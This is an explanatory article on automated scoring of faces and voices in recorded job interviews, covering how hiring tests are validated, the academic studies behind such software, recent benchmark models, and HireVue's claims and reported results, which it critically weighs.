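# Automated analysis of faces and voices in video job interviews: the claims, the evidence and the withdrawal

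## Background: recorded interviews and how a hiring test is judged

An asynchronous video interview is a job interview in which the candidate records answers to set questions with no interviewer present. Someone at the employer watches the recording later, or software scores it. From 2014 several companies, the largest of which was HireVue, sold software that based part of the score on the candidate's facial movements and voice. The companies said the scores showed traits and predicted performance at work. Scientists disputed these claims, and in 2020 HireVue stopped building facial analysis into new assessments. To follow the dispute, readers need some terms from personnel psychology, the study of how employers choose people, and some idea of how well ordinary interviewers do.

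### The recorded interview and its place in hiring

Recorded interviews are short. Dunlop, Holtrop and Wee (2022), in *How asynchronous video interviews are used in practice*, examined an Australian vendor's records of 627,999 candidates. Most interviews had four or five questions, and candidates typically got 30 seconds to prepare each answer and two minutes to record it. Few could see the questions beforehand or re-record an answer. The average candidate recorded 259 seconds of footage. Employers mostly kept the platform's default settings, so these figures probably reflect the vendor's choices more than any theory of interviewing.

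In *Assessing biasing factors in asynchronous video interviews*, Roulin, Koutsoumpis and colleagues attribute the format's popularity to flexibility and cost savings. Half-hour live interviews with 5,000 applicants take 2,500 hours. Watching 5,000 recordings of average length takes about 360 hours, with no appointments to arrange, and software that scores the recordings can remove most of those hours. But volume can't be the whole explanation, because the median interview in the Australian records had only 10 candidates.

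Applicants are less keen on recorded interviews. In a company survey, Werklabs' *Using Asynchronous Video Interviews*, 80 percent of respondents preferred a live interview, as did 90 percent of those who had done a recorded one. *The Unintended Effects of Recruitment Technology* notes that the extra stage also takes time from applicants, most of whom have little chance of getting the job at that point. It also questions how much employers learn from this stage beyond what they learn from automated CV screening, which most of them already use.

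An automated score can affect a hiring decision at several points. *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), by the algorithm-auditing consultancy ORCAA, covers one arrangement in detail. ORCAA examined a HireVue product that turned video answers and short games into scores for competencies such as adaptability, and then ranked the candidates. The highest-ranked went on to an in-person interview, and a human reviewer looked at those in the middle. The lowest-ranked received a rejection, so a candidate can lose the job under this arrangement without anyone having watched the recording. ORCAA had asked for a challenging case and warned that this one was not necessarily common.

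### From a face to a forecast

Software can do four different things with a video of a face, and people often confuse them.

Software can identify a person in a video by matching the face to a stored image. It can also detect a movement, such as a raised lip corner. Psychologists code such movements as facial action units, which record what moved but not what it means. The software can infer an emotion from a movement, such as happiness from a smile. It can also infer a lasting trait, such as conscientiousness, or predict how well the person will do the job next year.

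Each kind of claim about a person in a video needs its own evidence. A passport confirms who someone is, and a trained coder can check for a raised lip corner by going through the video frame by frame. Nobody can check an emotion that way, since a candidate may smile from politeness or nerves. Evidence of a trait or of future performance has to come from outside the video. Similarly, measuring a voice's pitch, loudness, pauses and speed doesn't establish that the speaker is anxious, let alone undependable. The accuracy of face recognition therefore doesn't support affect analysis, which is software that infers emotions, attitudes or traits from facial movement or voice.

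A product that goes from face to job performance by way of emotion and personality needs all of these claims to hold:

1. The software detects the movement correctly.
2. The movement indicates a state, such as enthusiasm.
3. That state, over a few minutes in front of a camera, indicates a lasting trait.
4. The trait predicts performance in the job.

Errors compound along the chain. A correlation measures how closely two things go together, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect), with negative values where one falls as the other rises. If each step carries information only through the step before it, the correlations multiply. We can generously assume that the detected movement correlates 0.9 with the true movement, the true movement 0.6 with state, and state 0.6 with trait. Those three figures are invented, but the correlation between trait and job performance has been estimated from research.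 In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put it at 0.21 for conscientiousness and 0.11 or less for the other four standard personality traits. For conscientiousness, the correlation across the whole chain would be 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.21, or about 0.07.

A vendor can avoid most of this by making no claim about emotion or personality and claiming only that certain patterns in past recordings went along with good performance. ORCAA describes HireVue's custom assessments in roughly these terms, with the client naming an outcome, such as sales or length of stay, and the model predicting it directly. Personnel psychology has a respectable precedent in empirically keyed biodata, which are questionnaires about a person's background in which each answer is weighted by its past correlation with performance. Sackett and colleagues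 report a validity of 0.38 for these, against 0.22 for biodata questionnaires that designers score by reasoning about what should matter. The approach is therefore legitimate, but it depends entirely on the correlation. The vendor needs a large sample, and it has no theory for judging whether a pattern found among one firm's sales staff will hold at another firm, or whether the model has picked up camera quality or accent.

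HireVue's standard assessments used another method, which Richard Landers, a psychologist who audited them, describes in a summary from HireVue (2020). Trained evaluators rated recordings for a trait such as composure, and a model then learned to predict their average rating. Such a model can accurately predict the impression a candidate makes, even if that impression is wrong. When the impression concerns personality, researchers call it apparent personality.

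### Five ways to judge a test

Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result for the same person when nothing relevant has changed. Landers reports a correlation of 0.72 between scores at two points in time, on average 37 days apart, for 181,610 HireVue video assessments, which is acceptable by the usual standards. This does not show what the scores mean, since software that ranked candidates by height would have a reliability close to 1.

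Construct validity is evidence that a score measures what it is named after, which psychologists call the construct. One way to get it is to compare a new test with an established one. HireVue also sold a game meant to measure empathy by having players recognise emotions. Among 186 people, its scores correlated 0.41 with scores on an established emotion-recognition test, so the two shared 17 percent of their variance (0.41 squared). Landers concluded that they did not measure the same construct, though he thought the overlap reasonable given how the tests differed. His audit also found a clearer problem in a personality game, whose "emotional stability" scale correlated more strongly with an established measure of extraversion than with one of emotional stability.

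Criterion validity is the correlation between a score and an outcome that matters. If an employer scores 300 applicants, hires them, and finds a year later that the scores correlate 0.3 with supervisors' ratings of their work, the criterion validity is 0.3. A score's agreement with the ratings people gave the interview videos does not count as criterion validity unless those ratings have been shown to predict performance.

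Incremental validity is how much a source of information improves prediction beyond the sources already in use. Sackett and colleagues combined six common selection methods and got a validity of 0.61. The cognitive ability test has a validity of 0.31 on its own, but the combination without it still reached 0.56, so the test added only 0.05. For video software, the relevant comparison is between a score based on the candidate's words and a score based on words and face together, because a product can predict performance quite well even if the face adds nothing.

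Adverse impact is a much lower selection rate for one group. American practice uses a four-fifths rule, under which a group's rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's. ORCAA gives the example of a test that 75 percent of men and 70 percent of women pass. The ratio is 0.70 / 0.75, or 0.93, which is within the rule. The ratio depends heavily on where the employer sets the pass mark. In structured interviews, according to Sackett and colleagues, Black candidates score on average 0.23 standard deviations below white candidates. If scores follow a bell curve and 90 percent of white candidates pass, about 85 percent of Black candidates do too, a ratio of 0.95. If only 10 percent of white candidates pass, about 6.5 percent of Black candidates do, and the same interview breaks the rule with a ratio of 0.65. A lottery would satisfy the rule in the long run but predict nothing, so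 a bias audit (an examination of whether results differ between groups) does not prove that a vendor's product works.

### What a correlation of 0.3 means for one candidate

Suppose a score correlates 0.3 with later performance ratings, and both follow a bell curve. A candidate who scores one standard deviation above average, ahead of about 84 percent of applicants, is expected to perform only 0.3 standard deviations above average. That candidate has about a 62 percent chance of being in the better half of performers, compared with 50 percent for someone picked at random. If two candidates are drawn at random, the one with the higher score is the better performer about 60 percent of the time. The spread of likely outcomes for any one person is still 95 percent of what it was without the test.

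If an employer hiring in bulk takes the top tenth of scorers, those hires will perform, on average, about half a standard deviation above the mean of the applicant pool. Over hundreds of hires, that may be worth a good deal of money. But about 29 in 100 of the candidates in the bottom tenth would also have performed above average. An employer that automatically rejected the lowest-scoring 500 of 5,000 applicants would therefore turn away roughly 145 above-average performers.

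Textbooks often square the correlation and say that a test with a validity of 0.3 "explains" 9 percent of the variance in performance. Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024), in *Selection tests work better than we think they do*, argue that this understates how well tests work. Supervisors' ratings are noisy, and on the estimates they cite, only 20 to 30 percent of the variance in ratings reflects the person rated. The rest comes largely from the raters, and a test of the applicant cannot predict it. If the ceiling is 25 percent, a test that explains 9 percent captures more than a third of what any test could predict. They add that even the best tests rarely exceed 0.20 before statistical correction, so an uncorrected 0.3 would be a good result.

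This seems right as a defence of testing in general, but it doesn't make the forecast of one candidate's rating any more accurate. Foster and colleagues also acknowledge that the predictable quarter may include biases that supervisors share. Part of the correlation for a model trained on such ratings could come from reproducing those biases.

### How well human interviewers predict

Psychologists had measured the validity of interviews long before anyone automated them. McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues (1994), in *The Validity of Employment Interviews*, pooled 245 correlations covering 86,311 people and found that validity depended partly on whether the interview was structured. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same job-related questions and the interviewer rates the answers on a fixed scale. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful and forms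 an overall view.

For two decades, the standard figures for how well interviews predict job performance came from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which gave correlations of 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones. Sackett and colleagues later lowered both figures, halving the one for unstructured interviews.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Low end of 80% interval |
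|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

Newer data account for some of the changes, but much of the revision concerns a correction for range restriction. People who have been hired tend to have a narrower range of test scores than applicants do. This lowers the correlation between scores and job performance, so researchers adjust it upwards according to how much the range narrowed. Most of the information about that narrowing came from studies that tested applicants and followed them into the job. However, about 80 percent of validity studies test existing employees who were chosen by other means, so the range of their scores has usually narrowed very little. Earlier meta-analyses applied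 the large correction from the applicant studies to both kinds of study.

In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth objected that range restriction can be substantial among existing employees too. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can be when the employer originally hired by a method that correlates above 0.70 with the new test and took no more than one applicant in ten. They find it implausible that the typical study met both conditions. Their answer is convincing for an average over many studies, but restriction could still be substantial in a single employer's data.

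Structured interviews also vary widely around the average. Their 80 percent interval runs from 0.18 to 0.66, so one firm's interview may predict several times better than another's. Huffcutt and Murphy suggest several reasons in *Structured interviews*. Researchers have listed as many as 18 elements of structure, and a typical interview uses about six of them, in varying combinations. Fluency also affects who gets hired. Huffcutt and Murphy describe a technically excellent tax accountant who comes across as distant and loses out to a livelier but less capable candidate. Speaking well is part of what an employer needs in a sales job, but in the accountant's case it adds error to the assessment. Software that scores pitch and pauses could easily make the same error with every applicant.

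Only testing can show how much of the 0.42 carries over to a recorded interview with an automated score. Landers classed HireVue's format as highly structured because every candidate got standardised questions with no follow-ups and the scoring never varied. That is a reason to expect the answers to contain useful information, whether a person or software scores them, but it is not evidence for adding facial analysis. Readers asked Sackett and colleagues how the new tools, including asynchronous video interviews, compared with the old ones. In 2023, nine years after the first of these products went on sale, Sackett and colleagues replied that they were eager to see such comparisons and hoped a body of validity evidence would soon accumulate.

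## The research behind the idea: how software turns a face and a voice into a score

In 2023 psychologists still lacked evidence that automated interview scores predict job performance. By then, computer scientists had spent about ten years on the easier problem of predicting the ratings people give after watching an interview. They did fairly well, and their papers explain each step from recording to score.

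### From recording to measurements

Chen, Zhao and colleagues, most of them at the American testing company Educational Testing Service, describe one of the more complete systems in *Automated Video Interview Judgment on a Large-Sized Corpus Collected Online* (2017). The system starts with a video of a single answer, up to two minutes long. OpenFace, a program for analysing faces, finds the face in each frame and estimates where the head and eyes are pointing. It also estimates whether each of 18 facial action units is present and how intense it is. At 30 frames a second, a two-minute answer has 3,600 frames, so the action units alone produce 64,800 intensity values.

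The software has to separate movements of the face from movements of the head. In *Automated Analysis and Prediction of Job Interview Performance* (2015), Naim, Tanveer and colleagues used a tracker that fits 66 points to the face. They corrected for the head's position, angle and distance from the camera, because otherwise a student who leaned forward would seem to have raised both eyebrows. They then measured distances such as the height of the eyebrows and the gap between the corners of the mouth. A separate program rated the smile in each frame from 0 to 100.

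Phonetics software measures the voice. The vocal features Naim and colleagues used included pitch, loudness, the length of pauses and small irregularities in pitch and loudness. Chen and colleagues transcribed the answers with IBM's speech recognition service. Naim and colleagues had paid people to type out every answer, including each "uh" and "umm". Naim's team counted words in 23 categories, such as first-person words and words about work, and added measures of fluency such as words per second.

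People talk for different lengths of time, so the software must reduce its measurements to a list of the same length for every answer. Naim and colleagues mostly took averages. They acknowledge that this loses the timing, and that a smile at a particular word might decide how an answer comes across. Chen and colleagues kept slightly more detail. They averaged the facial measurements over each half second, sorted the half seconds into 20 or 50 recurring patterns, and counted how often each pattern appeared, like counting the words in a document.

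### The regression

A model then turns the list into a score. In the simplest case it is a weighted sum:

ŷ = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

Here ŷ is the predicted score for one recording, and x₁ to xₚ are its p measurements. Researchers usually rescale each measurement so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Each weight w is the change in the predicted score when its measurement rises by one standard deviation, and b is the predicted score for a recording that is average on every measurement.

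To find the weights, researchers need recordings that already have scores, which they call labels. A computer then looks for the weights, and the value of b, that make this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

The first part adds up the squared errors over all the recordings, where yᵢ is the label of recording i and ŷᵢ is the model's prediction for it. The second part adds up the squares of the weights wⱼ, and the researchers choose λ to set how strongly large weights are penalised. Statisticians call this ridge regression. A variant called the lasso penalises the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares, which makes many of the weights exactly zero.

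The penalty, or regularisation, matters when recordings are scarce. Naim and colleagues list about 90 measurements and had 138 recordings. With that many weights, a model trained without a penalty could match its training labels very closely by fitting coincidences in the training data, and then do badly on anyone new. Researchers also test the model on recordings they held back from training.

Raters answered the question of whether to hire someone on a seven-point scale. In their published weights for that question, speaking one standard deviation faster than average added 0.138 points to the score, smiling one standard deviation more added 0.101, and using one standard deviation more filler words took off 0.126. A student who did all three would gain 0.113 points.

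However, individual weights are hard to interpret. The weight for positive-emotion words is negative, although Naim and colleagues write that these words were associated with better ratings. Both can be true because the measurements overlap, but that overlap makes the weights a poor source of advice for candidates.

The computer fits the weights in the same way whatever y represents, whether it is a supervisor's rating after a year in the job or a stranger's opinion of the video.

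### Words, voice and face in the first interview studies

In the study by Naim and colleagues, y, the score to be predicted, came from strangers who watched recordings of mock interviews. The recordings showed 69 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, each interviewed twice. Career counsellors asked them five general questions face to face, without a particular job in mind. The counsellors also rated the students, but they had given them feedback between the interviews, which might have affected the ratings. The researchers therefore used ratings from nine workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They chose these workers because their ratings of five test videos agreed with the counsellors' ratings.

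The better of the two main models, a relative of ridge regression that ignores small errors, predicted the ratings these workers gave well. The correlation was about 0.70 for overall performance and for hiring, and at least 0.75 for engagement, excitement and friendliness. Words were critical for predicting the overall and hiring ratings, while the voice mattered most for engagement and excitement. The face contributed least, partly because only about a dozen of the measurements concerned it, though smiling was the strongest single predictor of friendliness.

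These correlations may be too high. Each student was recorded in two interviews, and the researchers split the recordings at random into training and test sets. For about four in five test recordings, the same student's other interview would have been in the training set, so recognising the student could have improved the model's predictions.

In *I Would Hire You in a Minute* (2015), Nguyen and Gatica-Perez studied 62 real applicants for a short paid job persuading passers-by to take part in psychology studies. Human resources professionals watched the interviews and rated each applicant from 1 to 10, and the researchers used ridge regression to predict the ratings from nonverbal behaviour alone. The applicant's voice and patterns of speaking over the whole interview explained 39 percent of the variance in the ratings, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.62. Behaviour during a single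 question and answer explained up to 34 percent. The applicant's visible behaviour did not predict the ratings, but the researchers had measured only movement and nodding, not facial expressions.

The interviewer's nodding over the whole interview explained 43 percent, slightly more than the applicant's voice did. Presumably the interviewer nodded more at better answers. A recorded interview with no interviewer lacks this information.

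The researchers hired all 62 applicants regardless of how they had done. Because nobody was screened out, the study was a good opportunity to measure criterion validity without range restriction. But the outcome it used was the raters' impression of each applicant, not how many passers-by the applicant persuaded.

Chen and colleagues came closest to the conditions of a commercial product. They collected 1,891 usable answers from 260 people across the United States, who recorded themselves on their own devices. Five experienced raters judged each answer for personality, using adjectives such as "assertive" and "irresponsible", and said whether they would hire the person for an entry-level office job. For each rating, the researchers split the answers into a high half and a low half and tested whether a model could tell which half an answer belonged to. They report F1, a measure of classification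 accuracy on which 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0.5. A dash means that the model did no better than chance.

| Rating | Words | Voice | Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.86 | – | 0.56 |
| Agreeableness | 0.84 | – | 0.55 |
| Emotional stability | 0.83 | – | – |
| Openness | 0.81 | – | 0.54 |
| Extraversion | 0.78 | – | – |
| Would hire | 0.66 | 0.63 | – |

The action units, gaze and head position did not help predict the hiring rating. The voice did, but combining it with the words gave 0.65 at best, which was no better than the words alone, even for predicting impressions. A better method might have got more out of the face and voice, and Chen and colleagues say both need further investigation.

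The figures for words may also be too high. Raters used different adjectives for different kinds of question, but the ratings were split into high and low halves across all the questions together. If some questions drew higher ratings than others, a model could have done well on the personality ratings just by recognising which question the person was answering. The hiring question was the same throughout, and the figure for words there was only 0.66.

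### Fifteen seconds of a stranger

Another line of research did not use interviews. *Explaining First Impressions* (Escalante, Kaya and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition that used 10,000 YouTube clips of people talking to the camera, with an average length of 15 seconds. About 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers compared the clips in pairs, choosing which person seemed more friendly, more organised and so on, and which one they would rather invite to a job interview. A statistical model converted the 321,684 comparisons into a score for each clip. These labels reflect only apparent personality, since the workers knew nothing about the people beyond the clips.

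For the interview label, the organisers' best models had an accuracy of 0.887 from words, 0.903 from sound and 0.908 from the picture. Sound and picture together reached 0.916, and adding the words raised this by 0.0003. This is the reverse of what Chen and colleagues found, probably because fifteen seconds from a video blog contain little that is relevant to employment, so raters had to go by how people looked and sounded. The visual model also used the whole picture, including clothes and background, so its result is not evidence about facial movement in particular.

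An accuracy of 0.916 is less impressive than it looks, because a model that gave every clip the average score would already reach about 0.88. That estimate is based on the spread of scores reported in *I am empathetic and dutiful, and so will make a good salesman* (Malik, Dhillon and colleagues, 2022), which uses the same clips and defines accuracy as one minus the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

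The interview label also added little to the personality labels, which explained 91 percent of its variance. When Malik and colleagues excluded the clips with middling interview scores, a simple decision tree could sort the rest into high and low with 99 percent accuracy from the personality labels alone. The workers had no job description, and their ratings on the different labels seem mostly to reflect whether they liked or disliked the person overall.

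Escalante and colleagues write that research of this kind should not lead to systems that refuse people an interview because of their faces. They wanted it to help explain why a biased human assessor had refused someone an interview.

### Predicting impressions and predicting performance

In all these studies, the models learned from observers' ratings, so they predicted impressions rather than job performance. Such ratings are cheap and quick to collect, whereas performance ratings require an employer to hire people and wait. HireVue's standard assessments had the same limitation because they were based on trained evaluators' ratings.

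A model can predict raters' impressions very well and still be nearly useless to an employer. Suppose six candidates each record an interview and all get the job. The table gives invented rankings, from 6 (best) to 1, for the raters' impressions, the model's scores and the candidates' job performance a year later.

| Candidate | Raters | Model | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 4 |
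| C | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| F | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The model's ranking correlates 0.89 with the raters' ranking, which would be an outstanding result in any of the papers above. But it correlates only 0.09 with performance, compared with 0.20 for the raters' ranking. An employer who hired the model's top two candidates, A and B, would get an average performance rank of 3.5, the same as expected from picking two at random. The model ranks the second-best worker, E, last.

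Six people are too few to estimate anything, but the same reasoning applies to large samples. If a model correlates 0.7 with raters, the raters correlate 0.2 with performance, and the model has no other connection to performance, its correlation with performance is 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14. A model that copied the raters perfectly would reach 0.2. If the model may have other connections to performance, its correlation with performance could be anywhere from −0.56 to 0.84 given the first two figures, so someone has to measure it directly.

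### Why voice and face might still be worth measuring

Impressions could still be worth predicting if they partly reflect how people will work. They do affect who gets hired. Michelle Martín-Raugh, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Arlington, summarises a 2022 meta-analysis of 63 studies in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Professional appearance had the strongest effect on interview ratings, but eye contact, head movement and voice also mattered. The effects were weaker in field studies than in laboratory experiments, where the people playing applicants may not have been trying very hard. In *Can nonverbal cues be used to make meaningful personality attributions* (2009), DeGroot and Gooty argue that interviewers will draw conclusions from such cues however structured the interview is. They think interviewers would do better to treat the cues as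 information than to try to ignore them as bias.

The most direct evidence in favour comes from *Why visual and vocal interview cues can affect interviewers' judgments* (DeGroot and Motowidlo, 1999), which compared videotaped interviews with supervisors' ratings of the same people's work. A combined measure of pitch, speaking rate, pauses and variation in pitch and loudness correlated 0.18 with job performance among 60 managers at utility companies, and 0.20 among 110 managers at a news publisher. A visual measure of attractiveness, smiling, gaze, hand movement and posture correlated 0.14 with performance at the publisher, and 0.21 with interviewers' judgments.

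DeGroot and Motowidlo found that liking, trust and credibility explained the connection between voice and performance. That is plausible for managers, who depend on other people's cooperation, and it might hold in sales as well. The finding gives less reason to score the voice of a warehouse worker or a programmer. A pleasant voice may also win over the supervisor who rates the work, and then part of the correlation would come from higher ratings rather than better work.

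The samples were small, too. With 60 people, a correlation of 0.18 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.41, and the interval for the visual measure also includes zero. A correlation of 0.20 doesn't show that the voice adds anything beyond a score for the content of the answers. These results justified further research on voice and face, but they were weak support for using a product to reject applicants.

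### Models from 2025 and 2026

The tools have improved a great deal since then. Large pretrained models now convert speech, images and text into numerical summaries, so researchers no longer have to choose the measurements by hand. The task has changed less. In the 2025 AVI Challenge, an academic competition, teams received recordings of 644 people answering six interview questions. One part asked them to predict human raters' average scores for hireability and four qualities, such as integrity, on a scale from 1 to 5. *Listening to the Unspoken* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry for that part, which combined video, sound and text. Its mean squared error was 0.1824, so a typical prediction missed by about 0.43 of a point.

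*AVI-Personality* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared many current models on a very similar set of recordings, in which 646 people applied for a fictitious management traineeship. Four of the questions were meant to bring out particular traits, for example by asking about times when the person's workspace was disorganised. The models had to predict how psychologists rated four traits. The best model using only text had an average squared error of 0.125, compared with 0.161 for images alone and 0.190 for sound alone. The best combination of all three had an error of 0.123, a negligible improvement over text alone given that the test set contained only 130 people.

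Two unrelated visual models in the comparison had identical errors on every trait, averaging 0.214. Both had probably learned to give everyone roughly the average score, which would make 0.214 the error of a model that uses no information about the individual. The best text model's error was about 42 percent lower than that, and the best image model's was about 25 percent lower. The images contain information about how observers will rate someone, but most of it seems to duplicate what is in the words.

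Researchers are still working on combining the channels. *EMMR* (2026), which adds estimates of emotion, had the lowest error for conscientiousness in this comparison. *LLM-based Multimodal Personality Recognition via Facial Action Unit-Text Semantic Fusion* (2026) combines facial action units with text in a language model.

The labels in AVI-Personality are still impressions, though much better ones than the crowd workers gave for the YouTube clips. At least three psychologists rated each person after nine hours of training, and they ranked people consistently. For the questions aimed at particular traits, the reliability of their combined ratings was between 0.79 and 0.88. Yet the ratings correlated only 0.22 to 0.42 with the same people's answers to a personality questionnaire. Questionnaires are also flawed, particularly when applicants want to look good, but correlations this low mean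 that a model's scores can closely match the observers' ratings and still differ from how people describe themselves.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the psychologists' personality ratings explained 18 to 27 percent of the variance in recruiters' ratings of competence, compared with 3 to 11 percent for the questionnaires. They take this as evidence that the psychologists' ratings were valid. But the recruiters and the psychologists had watched the same recordings, so a fluent speaker could have impressed both groups. There was no real traineeship, so there was no performance to compare with either set of ratings.

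In 2026 the AVI Challenge replaced observers' ratings of personality with the candidates' own questionnaire scores. Hung, Suen and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Multimodal Embeddings for AI-Assisted Interview Assessment of Personality and Cognitive Ability*, explain why these are harder to predict. An observer forms an impression from the same video and audio the model receives, whereas a person's view of themselves may hardly show in a few short answers. Their system cut the average squared error from the organisers' baseline of 0.333 to 0.270, but they had tuned it on the same 64 people they used to measure the error. In a check without that tuning the error was 0.343, so the improvement may not hold for new candidates.

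The 2026 challenge also asked teams to sort candidates into three levels of cognitive ability, as measured by a test. Hung and colleagues' interview-based model put 34 of the 64 people in the right group. A simple model that used only gender, age, education and work experience got 37 right. Hung and colleagues concluded that a model can score well on this task without detecting cognitive ability in the interview, and that the simple model should serve only as a check on the data.

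## What vendors sold and claimed, 2014 to 2019

HireVue began selling automated interview scores in July 2014, a year before Naim and colleagues published their study of mock interviews. Over the next five years, firms in Europe, Canada and South Korea also began offering to analyze candidates' faces or voices. The vendors gave many figures on how much data their software collected and how much time it saved, but very few on how well its scores predicted job performance.

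### How HireVue's system worked, by its own account

HireVue already had a recorded-interview business and sold the scores as an add-on. Its launch announcement, published on the recruitment news site Onrec as *HireVue Announces World’s First Data-Driven Candidate and Interviewer Recommendation Engine*, described software that examined 15,000 attributes and scored each candidate by comparison with the employer's current top performers. The software also scored interviewers by how well their past ratings had matched later outcomes. Mark Newman, the chief executive, said this could be the most important innovation in recruiting in 25 years.

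Newman also said that the product analysed over 100,000 times more data than a CV. In Constellation Research's *News Analysis* (2014), a technology analyst took this to be a comparison of file sizes. That seems right, since 100,000 times a CV of about three kilobytes is 300 megabytes, a plausible size for a video interview. Most of that data would describe the background behind the candidate. The analyst had seen a demonstration and reported that each customer began with a default model, which HireVue adapted to the industry and then to the position. The analyst wanted to know how the software handled body language, but accepted that this was a trade secret.

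By June 2015 HireVue had about 500 customers across all its products and expected $50 million in sales that year, as Clancy reported in *HireVue recruits $45 million, expands into talent coaching* (2015). By November 2019 more than 100 employers were using its automated assessments, which had scored over a million people, according to The Washington Post's *A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job* (2019). That article also has the fullest public account from that time of how the system worked.

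The employer chose about half a dozen questions, and people already doing the job, from the best performers to the worst, answered them on camera. HireVue matched the recordings with records of their work, such as whether they had met sales quotas or how quickly they had resolved customers' calls, and trained a model to identify which features of the recordings went with good results. Candidates then took the same assessment. The software reported on traits such as "willingness to learn" and "personal stability", and put each candidate in a high, medium or low tier for likelihood of success. Employers could still pursue people in the bottom tier, but several told The Washington Post that they mostly focused on those the system ranked highest. Sarah Smart, Hilton's vice president of global recruitment, said recruiters rarely needed to look beyond that group.

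This design is sound in principle. It is a form of empirical keying, and it trains the model on records of work, which almost none of the academic studies of the time did. (HireVue's standard assessments were trained on evaluators' ratings instead.) However, the software measured far more attributes than an employer had staff in any one job.

Suppose an employer supplies 200 employees and the software measures 15,000 attributes, none of which is related to performance. By chance alone, between 60 and 70 of the attributes would correlate with performance at 0.2 or more, positively or negatively. If the attributes are independent, the strongest correlation would probably reach about 0.28, which looks as good as many genuine selection tests. Testing on held-back recordings would expose such coincidences. In an undated public statement on fair hiring, HireVue wrote that its models used only factors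 "scientifically validated as being predictive of job performance" in the role concerned. The company gave no sample sizes or correlations there, so outsiders could not tell how well the validation had gone.

### What HireVue claimed about data, faces and bias

HireVue probably wrote the undated statement before November 2019, because it reported a total of seven million interviews in the statement and had reached nearly 12 million by that month. The table lists the statement's main claims alongside those in the launch announcement and those that Nathan Mondragon, HireVue's chief industrial-organizational psychologist, made to the Post.

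| Claim | Speaker and date |
|---|---|
| The software examines 15,000 attributes | Launch announcement, July 2014 |
| A 30-minute assessment can yield up to 500,000 data points | Mondragon, November 2019 |
| Facial action units can make up 29 percent of a person's score | Mondragon, November 2019 |
| AI can process what a human processes in an interview "without bias" | Mondragon, November 2019 |
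| Expressions are "a very small percentage" of the characteristics reviewed | Company statement, undated |
| The model never notices age, gender or race | Company statement, undated |
| The approach is "measurably more accurate at predicting performance than human evaluators" | Company statement, undated |

The figure of 500,000 data points depends mostly on how often the software samples the video, and it is a poor measure of how much anyone has learned about the candidate. A system like the one Chen and colleagues built would collect 500,000 readings from facial action units alone in about fifteen and a half minutes. A two-second smile would supply 60 readings of the lip corners.

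The two statements about the face could both be true, because the one that says "very small" refers to the number of characteristics and Mondragon was talking about the score. If 500 of 25,000 measurements concerned the face, they would be 2 percent of the characteristics and could still account for 29 percent of the score. *In re HireVue*, a page by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, gives the company's own range for the share of the score based on facial expressions as 10 to 30 percent. That share is not very small, and a rejected candidate would care about it more than the number of characteristics, so the "very small" statement was more reassuring than it should have been.

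Neither number measures incremental validity. People who smile a lot may also use warmer words, and a model can then shift weight from the words to the smile without becoming more accurate. According to *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* (Maurer, 2021), HireVue stopped using facial analysis in March 2020 after internal research on the predictive power of language.

HireVue also claimed more than a statistical pattern. Mondragon said that facial movements helped determine how excited someone seemed about a task, or how they would behave around angry customers. According to Privacy International's *Emotional recognition technology enters recruitment*, HireVue used an emotion database from Affectiva, a company that analysed people's expressions for market research. In a post about the launch, HireVue had said it aimed to get to "the essence of a human being". Such claims need evidence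 that the software measures the traits it is said to measure, known as construct validity, and a correlation with sales figures cannot provide this. HireVue defined "personal stability", for example, as how well someone copes with irritable customers or colleagues, but the software could not observe this in a candidate sitting alone with a webcam.

HireVue said it checked the training data for bias before building a model, tested the model's results for differences between groups, removed any factors that contributed to those differences, and then retrained and retested the model. This procedure can reduce adverse impact, and many employers do nothing comparable with their human interviewers. The testing matters because a model that never receives a candidate's race or age may still infer them from an accent or a face.

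### The results customers reported

HireVue and its customers mostly cited faster hiring, lower costs and greater diversity. Unilever, the consumer goods company, credited the system with helping to save 100,000 hours of interviewing and about $1 million in recruiting costs a year. Leena Nair, its chief human resource officer, said the system had raised "diversity hires" by about 16 percent. Hilton executives said automated interviews had cut the average time to hire from six weeks to five days.

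Some of these figures are hard to interpret. If Unilever's reported savings in hours and dollars both cover a year, each hour saved was worth $10, which is low for a recruiter's time. Best Practice AI's *Unilever saved over 50,000 hours in candidate interview time* gives a different total, over 18 months, and describes the hours as candidates' time, so Unilever's larger figure may include candidates' time too. A 16 percent rise in diversity hires could mean, for example, an increase from 25 to 29 in every 100 hires, or from 25 to 41 if the 16 means percentage points. Neither Nair's remark nor HireVue's statement makes clear which groups counted or what the baseline period was.

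Cutting steps from the hiring process explains Hilton's time saving more simply than good predictions do. In a HireVue case study that Best Practice AI reproduces, Hilton replaced a process of several steps with a single video assessment, which would have saved time whatever the software measured. An earlier advertisement, HR Daily Advisor's *How Hilton HR Uses Digital Recruiting in 93 Countries and 4200 Hotels*, attributed almost the same improvement, from six weeks to six days, to digital interviewing and HireVue Insights together.

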